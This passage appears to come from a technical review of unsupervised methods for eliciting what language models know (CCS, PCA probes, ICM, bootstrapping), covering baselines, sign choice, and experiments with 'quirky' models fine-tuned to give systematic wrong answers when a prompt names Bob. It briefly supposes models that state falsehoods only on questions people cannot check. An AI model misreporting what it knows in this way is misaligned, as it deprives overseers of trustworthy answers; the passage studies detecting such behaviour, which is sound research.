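A floor can also look too low, so if a trained probe is scored with the better of its two signs, the random probes that set the floor should be too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests random directions as a control for probes that detect whether a model is being tested or used normally. Over 10 seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers), the random directions stay close to an AUROC of 0.5 in every layer of six models, while the trained probes reach 0.7 or more. An average near 0.5 is guaranteed if nobody chooses the sign, but the narrow spread shows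 that individual random directions didn't separate testing from normal use.

### Are twenty probes twenty different answers?

Random probes would not do so well if only one direction separated right answers from wrong ones. To see how many directions do, Roger ran CCS repeatedly, each time forcing the new direction to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all previous ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, with a single probe for all datasets, it fell from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second.

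He concluded that CCS finds one of many truth-like directions, and that picking out the model's beliefs may take far more than the few bits Burns had expected. Mixtures of good directions are often good too. Even if we count only the mixtures that either include or leave out each of the 20 directions, there are $2^{20}$ candidates, so picking one takes 20 bits.

Burns replied that the 20 probes may all sort the answers in the same way, in which case he would count them as one. This can happen, as in a toy example from Roger's own replies where every true statement is at (1, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1). The horizontal and vertical axes are orthogonal, but a probe along one classifies each statement the same way as a probe along the other. In a space with a thousand dimensions, a great many orthogonal probes can sort two well-separated clusters identically.

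Two other experiments by Roger seem to favour Burns's reading. When he ran CCS ten times on a dataset without the constraint, it found roughly the same direction each time, at least where it was accurate. When he removed the direction that joins the average true statement to the average false one, which takes labels to find, the accuracy of both CCS and a supervised probe fell to about 50%. Burns took this drop as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature, but commenters showed that much the same happens with artificial data, so it may reflect geometry more than anything about language models.

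Neither experiment shows how often the 20 probes agree, but two probes that are each right on 91% of the benchmark's questions can disagree on at most 18% of them. They could still disagree more often on questions outside the benchmark, such as those that people get wrong. Those are the questions where it matters whether one probe tracks the model's knowledge and another tracks human belief. Burns's reply therefore shows that orthogonal probes needn't differ in any important way, but it doesn't show that these 20 are the same.

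A commenter suggested pooling the 20 probes, which would be an easy way to check whether they make the same errors. A majority vote would get almost everything right if their errors were unrelated, but its accuracy would stay at about 91% if they all made the same errors. Roger didn't expect pooling to help much and left the experiment to others.

### Is the probe consistent on new questions?

CCS looks for consistent verdicts, so Roger checked whether its probes stay consistent on questions they weren't trained on. He compared their loss with that of a probe that ignores the text and always outputs the same number $p$:

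$$L(p) = p^2 + (2p - 1)^2$$

If a probe assigns the same probability $p$ to a statement and its negation, its CCS loss is $p^2 + (2p - 1)^2$, where the first term is the confidence loss and the second is the consistency loss. The slope is $2p + 4(2p - 1) = 10p - 4$, which is zero at $p = 0.4$, so the lowest loss such a probe can reach is $0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2$. CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on test questions.

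A probe can have a higher loss than a constant guess and still be accurate, because accuracy depends only on which half of a contrast pair gets the higher output. Suppose a probe outputs 0.95 for the right answer and 0.80 for the wrong one. It has classified both as true, and its loss is $0.80^2 + 0.75^2 \approx 1.20$, six times that of the constant guess. The averaged score is $(0.95 + 0.20)/2 = 0.575$, which is above 0.5 and therefore still correct. Roger found many test questions on which the probe classified both answers as true or both as false. He thinks CCS works because it finds a part of the activation space that contains information about the right answers, rather than a direction that behaves like truth.

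The original paper's histogram of confident, well-separated answers came from training data. Burns confirmed this and said he would make it clear, but he doesn't consider the difference between training and test questions essential. CCS needs no labels, so a user can include the questions of interest in the training set, and he wants the groups to be accurate.

That is a fair defence of the accuracy figures, but it doesn't show that consistency explains them. A probe with a thousand or more weights can reach a low loss on a few hundred training questions in many ways, so only a low loss on new questions would suggest that it has found a generally consistent feature. Roger recommends more data or stronger regularization (a penalty on large weights) to anyone looking for such a feature.

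### What an evaluation should report

An accuracy figure for an unsupervised method is much easier to interpret if it comes with the following:

- The scores of random probes on the same activations, with the same freedom to choose layers and signs as the trained probe.
- The spread over seeds, for both trained and random probes. Roger used ten seeds, which is cheap for linear probes.
- A sign fixed without the test labels, either by conjunctions or by separate labelled questions, and then kept for every dataset. Labelled questions cost the method its claim to use no labels at all, but a handful is enough for a strong probe.
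- Every choice that someone made with knowledge of the answers, including the layer, the prompt, the datasets and the balance of right answers, and which of the compared methods it helped.

A floor based on wording alone is also useful, because a random-probe floor doesn't show whether the trained probe has picked up on phrasing. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains a classifier on short word sequences from true and false statements, with no access to a model. On most of the truth datasets it examines, this classifier does little better than chance. In two tests of transfer to a new dataset, it does much worse than chance, because wording that went with true statements in the first dataset goes with false ones in the second. The better-of-two rule would have scored both results as well above chance.

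## Which baselines must it beat?

An unsupervised probe has to beat random probes, but nobody would use it if there were an easier way to get equally good answers. A researcher could ask the model directly, for example, or train it on whatever labels people can supply. These are the main alternatives, in order of how much information they use:

| Baseline | What it uses | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
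| Zero-shot answer | The question | The method finds something that the model's direct answer misses |
| Calibrated zero-shot answer | Also how often each answer is right | The gain is more than a correction of the model's bias towards one answer |
| Few-shot prompt with random labels | Also some examples of the task, labelled by coin flip | The gain is more than showing the model what kind of task this is |
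| Supervision on easier tasks | Correct labels for questions people can answer | Unlabelled hard questions are more useful than labelled easy ones |
| Human labels | People's answers to the questions themselves | The method avoids some of the errors that people make |
| Correct labels | The right answers | Little, since matching them is the usual goal |

A few-shot prompt shows the model a few labelled examples before the question. Human labels can be worse than no labels if people consistently make the same mistake about a question.

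### CCS against direct answers and correct labels

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets and six models. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The results are now mostly of historical interest, since the models are old and small by 2026 standards:

| Method | Average accuracy over five models |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8% |
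| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% |
| PCA probe | 70.1% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Supervised probe (the ceiling) | 83.7% |

One way to read these numbers is to ask how much of the gap between direct answers and the ceiling CCS closes. Starting from the calibrated answers, it closes about a quarter:

$$\frac{71.2 - 67.2}{83.7 - 67.2} = \frac{4.0}{16.5} \approx 24\%$$

Starting from the uncalibrated answers, CCS closes 8.4 points of a 20.9-point gap, or about 40%. The lower figure, 24%, is fairer because calibration and CCS both benefit from the balanced datasets. Even 24% is slightly too high, because CCS was scored with the better of its two signs on each dataset and the direct answers had no similar adjustment.

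Most of CCS's lead over the calibrated answers comes from one model, T5, where it scored 12.7 points higher. Its lead on the other four models averaged under 2 points, and on RoBERTa it did 2.2 points worse. RoBERTa and DeBERTa can't easily answer questions without extra training, so the researchers first fine-tuned both on a labelled dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The two models' "zero-shot" answers therefore include some supervision from a different task.

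On T0, which isn't in the averages, calibrated answers and the supervised probe both scored 90.5%, but CCS scored only 77.6%, or 84.8% when trained on all the datasets at once. The probe's score shows that the activations contained the information, and CCS missed a good deal of it. A method need not beat direct answers that already express all of the model's knowledge, but it should at least match them.

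In a comment on Burns's post, Paul Christiano found it unsurprising that CCS could compete with zero-shot answers, since a model may well have a clean representation of something close to what it is about to output. He was more interested in how far CCS improves on those answers, and estimated that it closes about half the gap between them and the supervised probe. His estimate is higher than either figure above.

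He also thought the gap between CCS and the supervised probe is hard to interpret. CCS's failure to match the probe would be a negative result if the probe simply gave the model's honest answers, but the probe probably also learns about the task definition from its labels. For example, a film review can praise the acting and criticize the plot. A supervised probe can learn from the labels whether this dataset counts such reviews as positive, but an unsupervised method cannot. Some of the remaining gap may therefore have nothing to do with the model's knowledge.

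### How much does the consistency loss add?

The PCA probe doesn't use the CCS loss, yet it scored only 1.1 points lower than CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons, who pointed out in 2023 that the PCA probe is roughly 97–98% as effective as CCS. This suggests that the contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's performance.

The percentage makes the two methods look a little closer than they are, since by the same measure a coin flip is 70% as effective as CCS. Their leads over the calibrated answers may be a more useful comparison. CCS leads by 4.0 points and the PCA probe by 2.9, so CCS's loss function accounts for about a quarter of a small lead.

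Some algebra explains why the two methods are so similar. Let $u$ and $v$ be the positions of the two halves of a contrast pair along some direction, after subtracting the means. PCA looks for the direction in which $u - v$ varies most, which means making this average as large as possible:

$$\overline{(u - v)^2} = \overline{u^2} + \overline{v^2} - 2\,\overline{uv}$$

The first two terms are large when both halves are far from zero, which is roughly what the confidence loss rewards. The last term adds to the total when $u$ and $v$ have opposite signs, which is roughly what the consistency loss rewards. So PCA on contrast pairs already favors confident and consistent directions, even though it wasn't designed to.

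Farquhar and colleagues also checked how often CCS and PCA give the same answer. If two methods were each right 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. In every case tested, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this calculation predicts from their accuracies. The researchers conclude that the consistency condition has little effect. But the shared errors could also arise because the activations for some questions don't contain the answer, which would tend to make every probe fail on them.

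Schouten and Bloem (2025) give more direct evidence in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, where they removed parts of the CCS loss. They tested Llama 2 on five datasets where CCS works well, using 30 random starts on each. Accuracy averaged about 96% with the full loss, 94% without the consistency loss, and 65% without the confidence loss.

The confidence loss seems to do more than stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Schouten and Bloem tried two other ways to prevent this, separately and together, and accuracy stayed low. Their explanation is that a probe's output can only get close to 0 or 1 if the activations lie far out along its direction, so the confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, which correspond to salient features. On easy datasets made of contrast pairs, truth is often one of the most salient features,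 so this push leads to the right answers.

The same paper contains evidence that the CCS loss sometimes matters a great deal. The researchers read the activations at two places, the answer itself and the full stop after it:

| Dataset | PCA at the answer | CCS at the answer | PCA at the full stop | CCS at the full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 56% | 92% |
| Cities | 99% | 99% | 51% | 98% |
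| Amazon reviews | 94% | 94% | 53% | 93% |
| Spanish–English translation | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 87% | 87% | 88% |

On three of the five datasets, moving by one token, to the full stop, reduces PCA to little better than chance but barely affects CCS, presumably because something other than truth varies most there. So the CCS loss adds little when truth is the most salient difference between the halves of a contrast pair, but can add a lot when it isn't.

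Schouten and Bloem think relative consistency is what matters. Any direction along which the activations hardly vary looks consistent, because both halves are near zero. A better sign is that the halves cancel out even though the activations vary a lot along the direction. Two methods they built on this idea scored between 93% and 99% at the full stop on the three datasets where PCA failed.

### How ICM finds its labels

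ICM needs a way to measure how well a set of labels fits together and a way to search for a good set. Each example is a claim that the model labels true or false, such as a proposed solution to a maths problem.

Write $D$ for a set of examples with labels $y_i$ for texts $x_i$. Wen and colleagues score the set in two parts. Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label when it sees all the others:

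$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}\right)$$

This sum is high (close to zero) if the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can pick up. The other part, $I(D)$, counts contradictions between labels. The score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\, P(D) - I(D)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts and starts at 50.

For example, take the claims "3 + 4 = 7", "5 + 5 = 10" and "5 + 5 = 8", with invented probabilities:

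| Labels | Probability of each label, given the other two | $\alpha P(D)$ | $I(D)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true, false | 0.90 | −15.8 | 0 | −15.8 |
| True, false, true | 0.40 | −137.4 | 0 | −137.4 |
| True, true, true | 0.95 | −7.7 | 2 | −9.7 |

(The contradiction in the last row counts twice because the formula goes through every pair in both orders.) The score prefers the correct labels to the ones that swap the last two, as it should. But it prefers "true" for everything even more, because a model that has seen only "true" in its prompt will confidently predict another one. The penalty is too small to prevent this. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone still left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly during its search:

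1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Choose another example, preferably one that could contradict an example with a label. ICM can also choose one that it labelled earlier, which lets it correct mistakes.
3. Give this example the label that the model considers most likely after seeing all the other labelled examples.
4. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent way of labelling that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
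5. Accept the change if the total score went up. If the score went down by $d$, accept it anyway with probability $e^{-d/T}$.

$T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being accepted at $T = 10$, but less than 1% at $T = 1$. Accepting some bad changes early makes the search less likely to get stuck with a poor set of labels. The search takes two to four rounds per example on average.

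Under ICM's simple consistency rules, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be true, and "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A" when two replies are compared. Without these rules, ICM almost always gave every example the same label on Alpaca, but on TruthfulQA this was rare and results were only moderately worse. Wen and colleagues therefore consider mutual predictability the more important part.

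### ICM's results on three benchmarks

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on ICM's labels and on labels from other sources. They used the version with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and the one with 70 billion for the other two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | GPT-4o's labels | Human labels | ICM | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 75.1% | – | 77.0% | 78.1% |
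| TruthfulQA | 60% | 81.9% | – | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 65.2% | 65.5% | 68.0% | – |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, ICM closes about 96% of the gap between zero-shot answers and training on correct labels, far more than CCS did on its benchmarks. It also beats labels from GPT-4o, a larger model that OpenAI trained extensively on human feedback. The team found the results suspiciously good at first, so they repeated the experiments on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and one of them replicated the findings on a Claude model with separate code.

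The TruthfulQA result has a problem that those checks wouldn't reveal. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in a January 2026 post on ICM, explain that the consistency rule for this benchmark uses the answer key. Two answers to the same question must get the same label if their labels match in the key, and opposite labels if they don't. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The key marks all four false, so the rule makes ICM label them all true or all false. If the model confidently labels Rome false, the rule supplies the correct labels for the other three. They don't estimate how many points this adds to ICM's score.

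On Alpaca, the test labels are majority votes among four people, while each human training label comes from one person. ICM's lead of 2.5 points, about 23 of the 933 test comparisons, means that its labels predict a group's judgment better than single annotators' labels do. It can't mean that ICM's labels are more accurate than human judgment in general, because the test counts the majority vote as correct.

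In another experiment, Wen and colleagues flipped some correct labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Prompts with these labels did substantially worse than prompts with ICM's, so ICM's mistakes must differ from random noise. The researchers suspect that the mistakes match the model's own understanding of the task. That would support the claim that ICM elicits this understanding, but it would also make the mistakes harder to notice, because they would be consistent with the other labels.

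### When the model can't tell what the labels mean

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". That poem was always the right answer, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing.

The method failed because the model had no way to know that the labels depended on whether a poem contained the word "sun", even though it could easily detect the word. Wen and colleagues say the method can only elicit concepts that are salient to the model for the given task. A person with labels could have conveyed the rule with a few examples.

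Failing this test shouldn't count against ICM, since no method without labels could pass it. But the failure shows that labels can both specify which question the model should answer and provide the answers. Unsupervised elicitation has to work without either, and a comparison with supervised training measures the combined effect of lacking both.

### Can ICM replace human labels for an assistant?

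Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train chat assistants, and the results changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, from June 2025, ICM labeled about 6,000 examples from the data Anthropic used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a reward model on these examples, used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000, and trained the final reward model on the full set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on human labels. The assistant trained with the ICM-based reward model won 60% of comparisons against the assistant trained with the human-supervised one.

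The later version replaces this with an experiment on a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, using 5,000 comparisons. Wen and colleagues report that the two assistants now do about equally well on average. The unsupervised one scores higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding, perhaps because Anthropic's human labels are particularly good for tasks with clear right answers. In an appendix, however, the human-supervised reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet beats ICM's on average when 5,000 labels are available, and on two hard parts of RewardBench it reaches 66% while most of the others are close to chance.

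The earlier result may still be right, since the two differ in models, amount of data and judges. Wen and colleagues still find a slight advantage for ICM with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the evidence on training assistants now comes closer to showing that ICM can replace a large part of human supervision than that ICM beats it. ICM still does better when human labels are scarce. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained on 5,000 examples labelled by ICM beats one trained on 512 human labels by 6%.

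In both versions, another Anthropic reward model judges the assistant's answers. If that model shares the blind spots of the people who helped train it, it will reward an assistant for having them too. So although the experiments are good evidence that ICM is practical, they are weak evidence about whether it elicits knowledge that people lack.

### How much of ICM do simpler methods reproduce?

ICM combines several ideas, and Shrivastava and colleagues tested which of them matter. They used the same datasets and similar settings, but none of their methods optimizes mutual predictability directly.

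A simple baseline puts a few examples into the prompt and labels half of them true and half false at random. These labels contain no information about the right answers, but four such examples still raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, accuracy with a single randomly labeled example came within a point of accuracy with a correctly labeled prompt.

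Bootstrapping uses the model's zero-shot answers to some questions as labels in a few-shot prompt for other questions. The new answers tend to be more accurate, so they can serve as labels in the next prompt. In the main experiments, zero-shot answers went into prompts with 8 examples, and the resulting answers went into prompts with 128. The best simple method also enforces consistency after each round. If a maths problem has several proposed solutions, it labels the one the model rates highest as true, along with any that give the same numerical answer, and labels the rest as false.

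The table shows how much of the gap to correct labels each method closes. For prompting, the gap is between zero-shot answers and answers given with a long prompt of correct labels. For fine-tuning, it is between the model before fine-tuning and the model fine-tuned on correct labels.

| Method | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
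| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

They also tried keeping only the model's most confident answers between rounds, because ICM might work by labelling easy questions first. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round but added little after two.

On Alpaca and GSM8K, even fine-tuning the model on its own zero-shot answers, after making them consistent, came close to fine-tuning on correct labels. The GSM8K consistency rule works well partly because each question has more than one proposed solution, so a confident answer about one is evidence about the others. A user with only one proposed answer per question couldn't apply the rule, so the researchers enforced consistency only on training examples, not during the final test.

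The simple methods also need much less compute. ICM re-evaluates all its existing labels whenever it adds one, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with the larger Llama on four high-end graphics processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

The comparison with ICM is imperfect because Shrivastava and colleagues had to use the scores from the original ICM paper. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search finished. The ICM team confirmed that their settings were right, and other researchers told them of similar trouble. Stopping the search at 75% would have been unfair, because nobody would know when to stop without ground-truth labels.

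They also found that the original prompts ended with an unnecessary space. Words rarely follow a stray space in the Llama models' training text, and the models tend to predict a number there. Removing the space improved zero-shot answers slightly and few-shot answers with random labels more. Some of ICM's lead over the zero-shot baseline therefore came from this formatting mistake, though the mistake may have lowered ICM's own scores too.

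### Does matching correct labels reveal hidden knowledge?

The random-label baseline suggests that much of ICM's improvement comes from showing the model examples of the task, rather than from drawing out answers it already knew. Random labels carry no information about the answers, so any improvement from them must come from the examples themselves, which show the model what the questions look like and that it should reply "true" or "false". By this measure, at least half of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with correct labels came from the model not understanding the task.

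This is still elicitation in a sense, because the model could judge the solutions and a bare question didn't get it to do so. But confusion about a prompt's format is a much easier problem than answers that follow human error.

On GSM8K, prompts with random labels reached about 61%, while prompts with correct labels reached about 68% with 16 examples. That 7-point difference depends on the labels being correct. Bootstrapping recovers most of it without any labels, so the model contains information about which solutions are correct that neither a bare question nor randomly labeled examples bring out.

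Even so, this doesn't show what kind of information it is, because a method that elicits what an informed person would say would also match training on correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to elicit superhuman knowledge, because the methods may fail when some human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong. ICM's score doesn't clearly prevent this either, since labels that follow a widespread mistake can be easy to predict from one another and free of contradictions.

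The same applies to probes. Shrivastava and colleagues built a probe based on mutual predictability that did about as well as CCS, often close to the supervised ceiling. They take this as another case of simple unsupervised methods doing surprisingly well on datasets that weren't designed to be hard for them. Reaching the ceiling on such a dataset is therefore very weak evidence that a new method works.

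### Where must it beat supervision?

It is strange to require a method to beat correct labels, which already contain the answers it is meant to find, and falling short of them isn't always a failure. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by around 10 percentage points, while the unsupervised methods mostly stayed at the same accuracy or fell to 50–55%. The researchers attribute the gap to the large number of correct labels teaching the model new things, which no elicitation method can do.

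Because the supervised ceiling rises with the number of labels, a plot of accuracy against the number of labels would be more informative than a single figure. A jump after 16 labels is probably elicitation, because 16 solved problems can't teach a model much mathematics. A slow rise over the next 30,000 labels probably includes a lot of learning. A method that tracks what the model already knows should at least match the accuracy reached in the early jump, but it can reasonably miss the later gains.

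How hard it is to beat a model trained on human labels depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Suppose people mislabel 20% of the questions. If these mistakes are random, a model trained on the labels can still learn the right rule and may score well above 80%. If people instead make the same mistake on every question of a certain type, such as elegant but invalid proofs, the model will learn to make it too and stay near 80%. An unsupervised method that scores 85% might lose in the first case but would win in the second.

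An unsupervised method has to beat human labels only where people tend to make the same mistakes. Where their mistakes are scattered, a method that does slightly worse could still be worth using because it's cheaper, but there would be no safety reason to prefer it. Alpaca can't test the case of shared mistakes because it scores answers against a majority vote, which removes scattered mistakes but keeps the ones most people share. A method that avoided those shared mistakes would lose points. The comparison has to use questions that people get systematically wrong but researchers can score. ICM has beaten human labels on one task that people do badly at, guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post.

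On questions like these, where people may be wrong, training on easier questions with reliable labels is also a stronger baseline than training on human labels for the hard ones. Hase and colleagues measure this easy-to-hard generalization, but Wen and colleagues don't list it among their baselines for ICM. An unsupervised method may be able to beat it, since a commenter under the post by Shrivastava and colleagues reports that training only on easy examples doesn't work that well in practice if the hard ones are different enough. But easy labels also show the model which question it is supposed to answer, which ICM lacked in the poem experiment. An unsupervised method has no clear use if it can't do better on hard questions than training on a few hundred easy labels.

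## Is it right when the model's own answers are wrong?

Questions where the model knows the right answer but states a wrong one are the most direct test of whether a method tracks the model's knowledge or its output, because the two differ only on those questions. If the method is wrong whenever the model is, it doesn't find any knowledge that the model doesn't state, and asking the model directly would work just as well.

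Scoring the test takes some care. Suppose a model knows the answers to all the test questions but gives false answers to some of them:

| What the method does | Accuracy where the model answers correctly | Accuracy where the model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the model's knowledge | 100% | 100% |
| Copies the model's output | 100% | 0% |
| Reverses the model's output | 0% | 100% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |

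Accuracy on the questions the model answers wrongly isn't enough alone, because a method that reverses the model's output gets them all right. Scoring a probe with whichever sign gives higher accuracy makes this worse. If the model answers every test question falsely, a probe that copies its output scores 0%, and flipping the sign turns that into 100%. Researchers should therefore fix the sign on questions the model answers truthfully, and report accuracy both on those questions and on the ones it answers wrongly.

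### Misleading a model with false examples

Burns and colleagues tried to make models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with a list of wrongly answered questions. According to this prefix, Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955, the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, and the square root of banana is 42. A model trained to continue text might keep giving wrong answers even if it could otherwise answer correctly.

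On UnifiedQA the experiment went as they hoped. The prefix cut the model's calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. On the other models, the prefix did much less:

| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with prefix | CCS | CCS with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 83.8% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 56.0% | 71.5% | 73.2% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 88.2% | 77.6% | 75.0% |
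| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 75.5% | 78.5% | 75.4% |
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 65.6% | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 61.2% |

Zero-shot accuracy fell by less than 3 points on three of these five models and rose on the other two. If the prefix barely changes a model's answers, CCS's stability on that model doesn't show that CCS would stay accurate if the answers were false. On DeBERTa, CCS lost more accuracy than the zero-shot answers did. The evidence that CCS can stay accurate when a model's answers are wrong therefore comes from one model out of six.

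It isn't clear that the prefix misled even UnifiedQA. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues report that models behaved much the same when the answers in the prefix were correct. They suggest that the prefix may lower accuracy only because it makes the prompt unlike the text the model was trained on.

Burns and colleagues also looked at the words UnifiedQA ranked as most likely when classifying film reviews. Without the prefix, the top words were "positive" and "negative". With it, most of the likely words had nothing to do with sentiment, and many were numbers, like some of the answers in the prefix. They take this as some evidence that the model was imitating false text. But predicting a number after a film review seems like confusion about the task, which is different from knowing that a review is positive and answering "negative". The accuracy of 70.9% also suggests confusion, because a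 model that had learned to answer wrongly would score below 50% on these balanced datasets.

The result also depends on which part of the model the probe reads. The stable CCS figures come from the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that reads the text. For these figures, the encoder received the question with a proposed answer and the decoder's input was left empty, so the probe was reading a part of the model that wasn't producing an answer. On activations from the decoder, which is closer to the output, the prefix reduced CCS's accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as large a drop as in the zero-shot answers.

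Another experiment in the same paper is better evidence that CCS doesn't just copy the output. It uses a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and a prompt that puts "positive" or "negative" before the review instead of after it. The model's prediction at the last word of the review should then reveal little about the review's sentiment. Answers based on that prediction were right 71.6% of the time, while CCS was right 93.7% of the time. However, this tests CCS on an uninformative output rather than a false one, because nothing in the setup pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

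### Models trained to make mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained models to give wrong answers. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The resulting "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. On addition problems with Bob in the prompt, for example, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 23 + 45 = 78. On product reviews, it judges the text by whether it contains any of 2,000 listed positive words.

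The probes were trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the right answer is also what the model will output, so a probe could learn to track either. Testing on Bob's prompts, where the two can differ, shows which one it learned.

Each probe is scored by the share of the AUROC gap between a floor and a ceiling that it recovers. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a probe trained to predict the correct answers on Alice's prompts. In the hardest version of the test, the probes are trained on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor in that version is 0.53 and the ceiling is 0.87.

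| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones | All questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (supervised) | 81% | 68% | – |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs (supervised) | 89% | 75% | – |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| PCA probe | 66% | 54% | 36% |

All four probes track the truth better than Bob's answers do. CCS's 54% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71 (0.53 + 0.54 × 0.34), compared with 0.79 for the best supervised probe. This result is much better evidence than the prefix experiment, because the model has definitely learned to give the wrong answers and the probes were not trained on Bob's prompts.

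The results in the last column are discouraging for unsupervised elicitation. Training only on Alice's prompts requires knowing where the model is truthful. Someone without that knowledge would have to train on everything, which is how these methods are meant to be used. CCS then recovers only 15% of the gap, an AUROC of about 0.58, even though Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to choose the probe's sign. On a dataset of science questions, both unsupervised probes did worse than the floor. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and the PCA probe don't benefit directly from being unsupervised.

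They don't establish why accuracy falls. Training on everything adds both hard questions and Bob's prompts, and either could be the cause. The feature "the character in this prompt would say yes" may be as consistent under negation as truth is. With Bob's prompts in the training set, that feature would fit the CCS loss on every pair but disagree with the truth on many of them.

CCS's results also depend on how the prompts are worded. The main experiments use one template per dataset. When Mallen and colleagues mixed ten or more differently worded templates for Mistral 7B, one of the models, the share of the gap CCS recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 67% to about zero, while ordinary logistic regression rose from 63% to 70%. Ending every template with the same question, which asked whether the statement was factually correct, brought CCS back up to 52%.

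### Which layer to read

Quirky models show the same difference between earlier and later activations as UnifiedQA. In the middle layers, a supervised probe trained on Alice's prompts generally still gave correct answers on Bob's. In later layers, it sometimes gave Bob's answers instead. So the model seems to first compute something close to the truth and then apply Bob's mistake.

Mallen and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing a layer. They use the earliest informative layer, meaning the first whose probe has an AUROC on Alice's prompts at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's. If the best layer reaches 0.90, for example, the chosen layer must reach at least 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. The rule needs labels, but only for prompts on which the model is truthful.

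CCS and the PCA probe rarely switch to Bob's answers in any layer, and their scores on Alice's prompts predict fairly well how they will do on Bob's. Supervised probes that score equally well on Alice's prompts can behave very differently on Bob's. However, these unsupervised probes often score low on Alice's prompts. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a supervised method that shares their tendency to ignore the context.

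The probes can also help by flagging unusual questions rather than answering them. Detectors built from the probes' outputs in every layer on Alice's easy questions measured how unusual the pattern was for each new question. They separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95 for the best supervised probes and about 0.9 for the unsupervised ones. The detectors were nearly perfect on most datasets where the model treats the two names differently and worse on those where it hardly does. This suggests that they respond to the change in how the model answers, because a detector that only detected the name Bob should work on every dataset.

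### What a planted error leaves untested

The quirky models were unusually likely to represent the truth because their training rewarded correct answers on Alice's prompts, which had the same format as Bob's. Every model therefore needed a way to compute the right answer. A supervised probe trained on Bob's prompts with correct labels recovers 98% of the gap, so the information is still present when the model responds to those prompts. A model that learned from human raters to defend a popular mistake wouldn't have been separately trained to answer the same questions correctly.

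Bob's mistakes also follow a simple rule and have a visible trigger. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model could instead use the same untruthful procedure everywhere, with errors appearing only on questions that people can't check. No prompt would then bring out truthful behaviour, so there would be nothing like Alice's prompts to train on.

Some of the prompts don't make the model say anything false. Four of the 12 datasets contain questions such as "Does Bob think that Lima is in the Northern hemisphere?", and the correct answer is Bob's opinion even if he is wrong. A probe that detects where Lima is, rather than what Bob thinks, has found something the model didn't output but also didn't misreport.

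Another worry is that the main experiments used light fine-tuning, which changed the models' weights only slightly and might have left the original knowledge unusually intact. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights, the average share of the gap that probes recovered fell only from 56% to 53%, and it rose slightly for CCS. The share also increased with the capability of the original model, which is encouraging for larger models, but both results concern the same kind of planted error.

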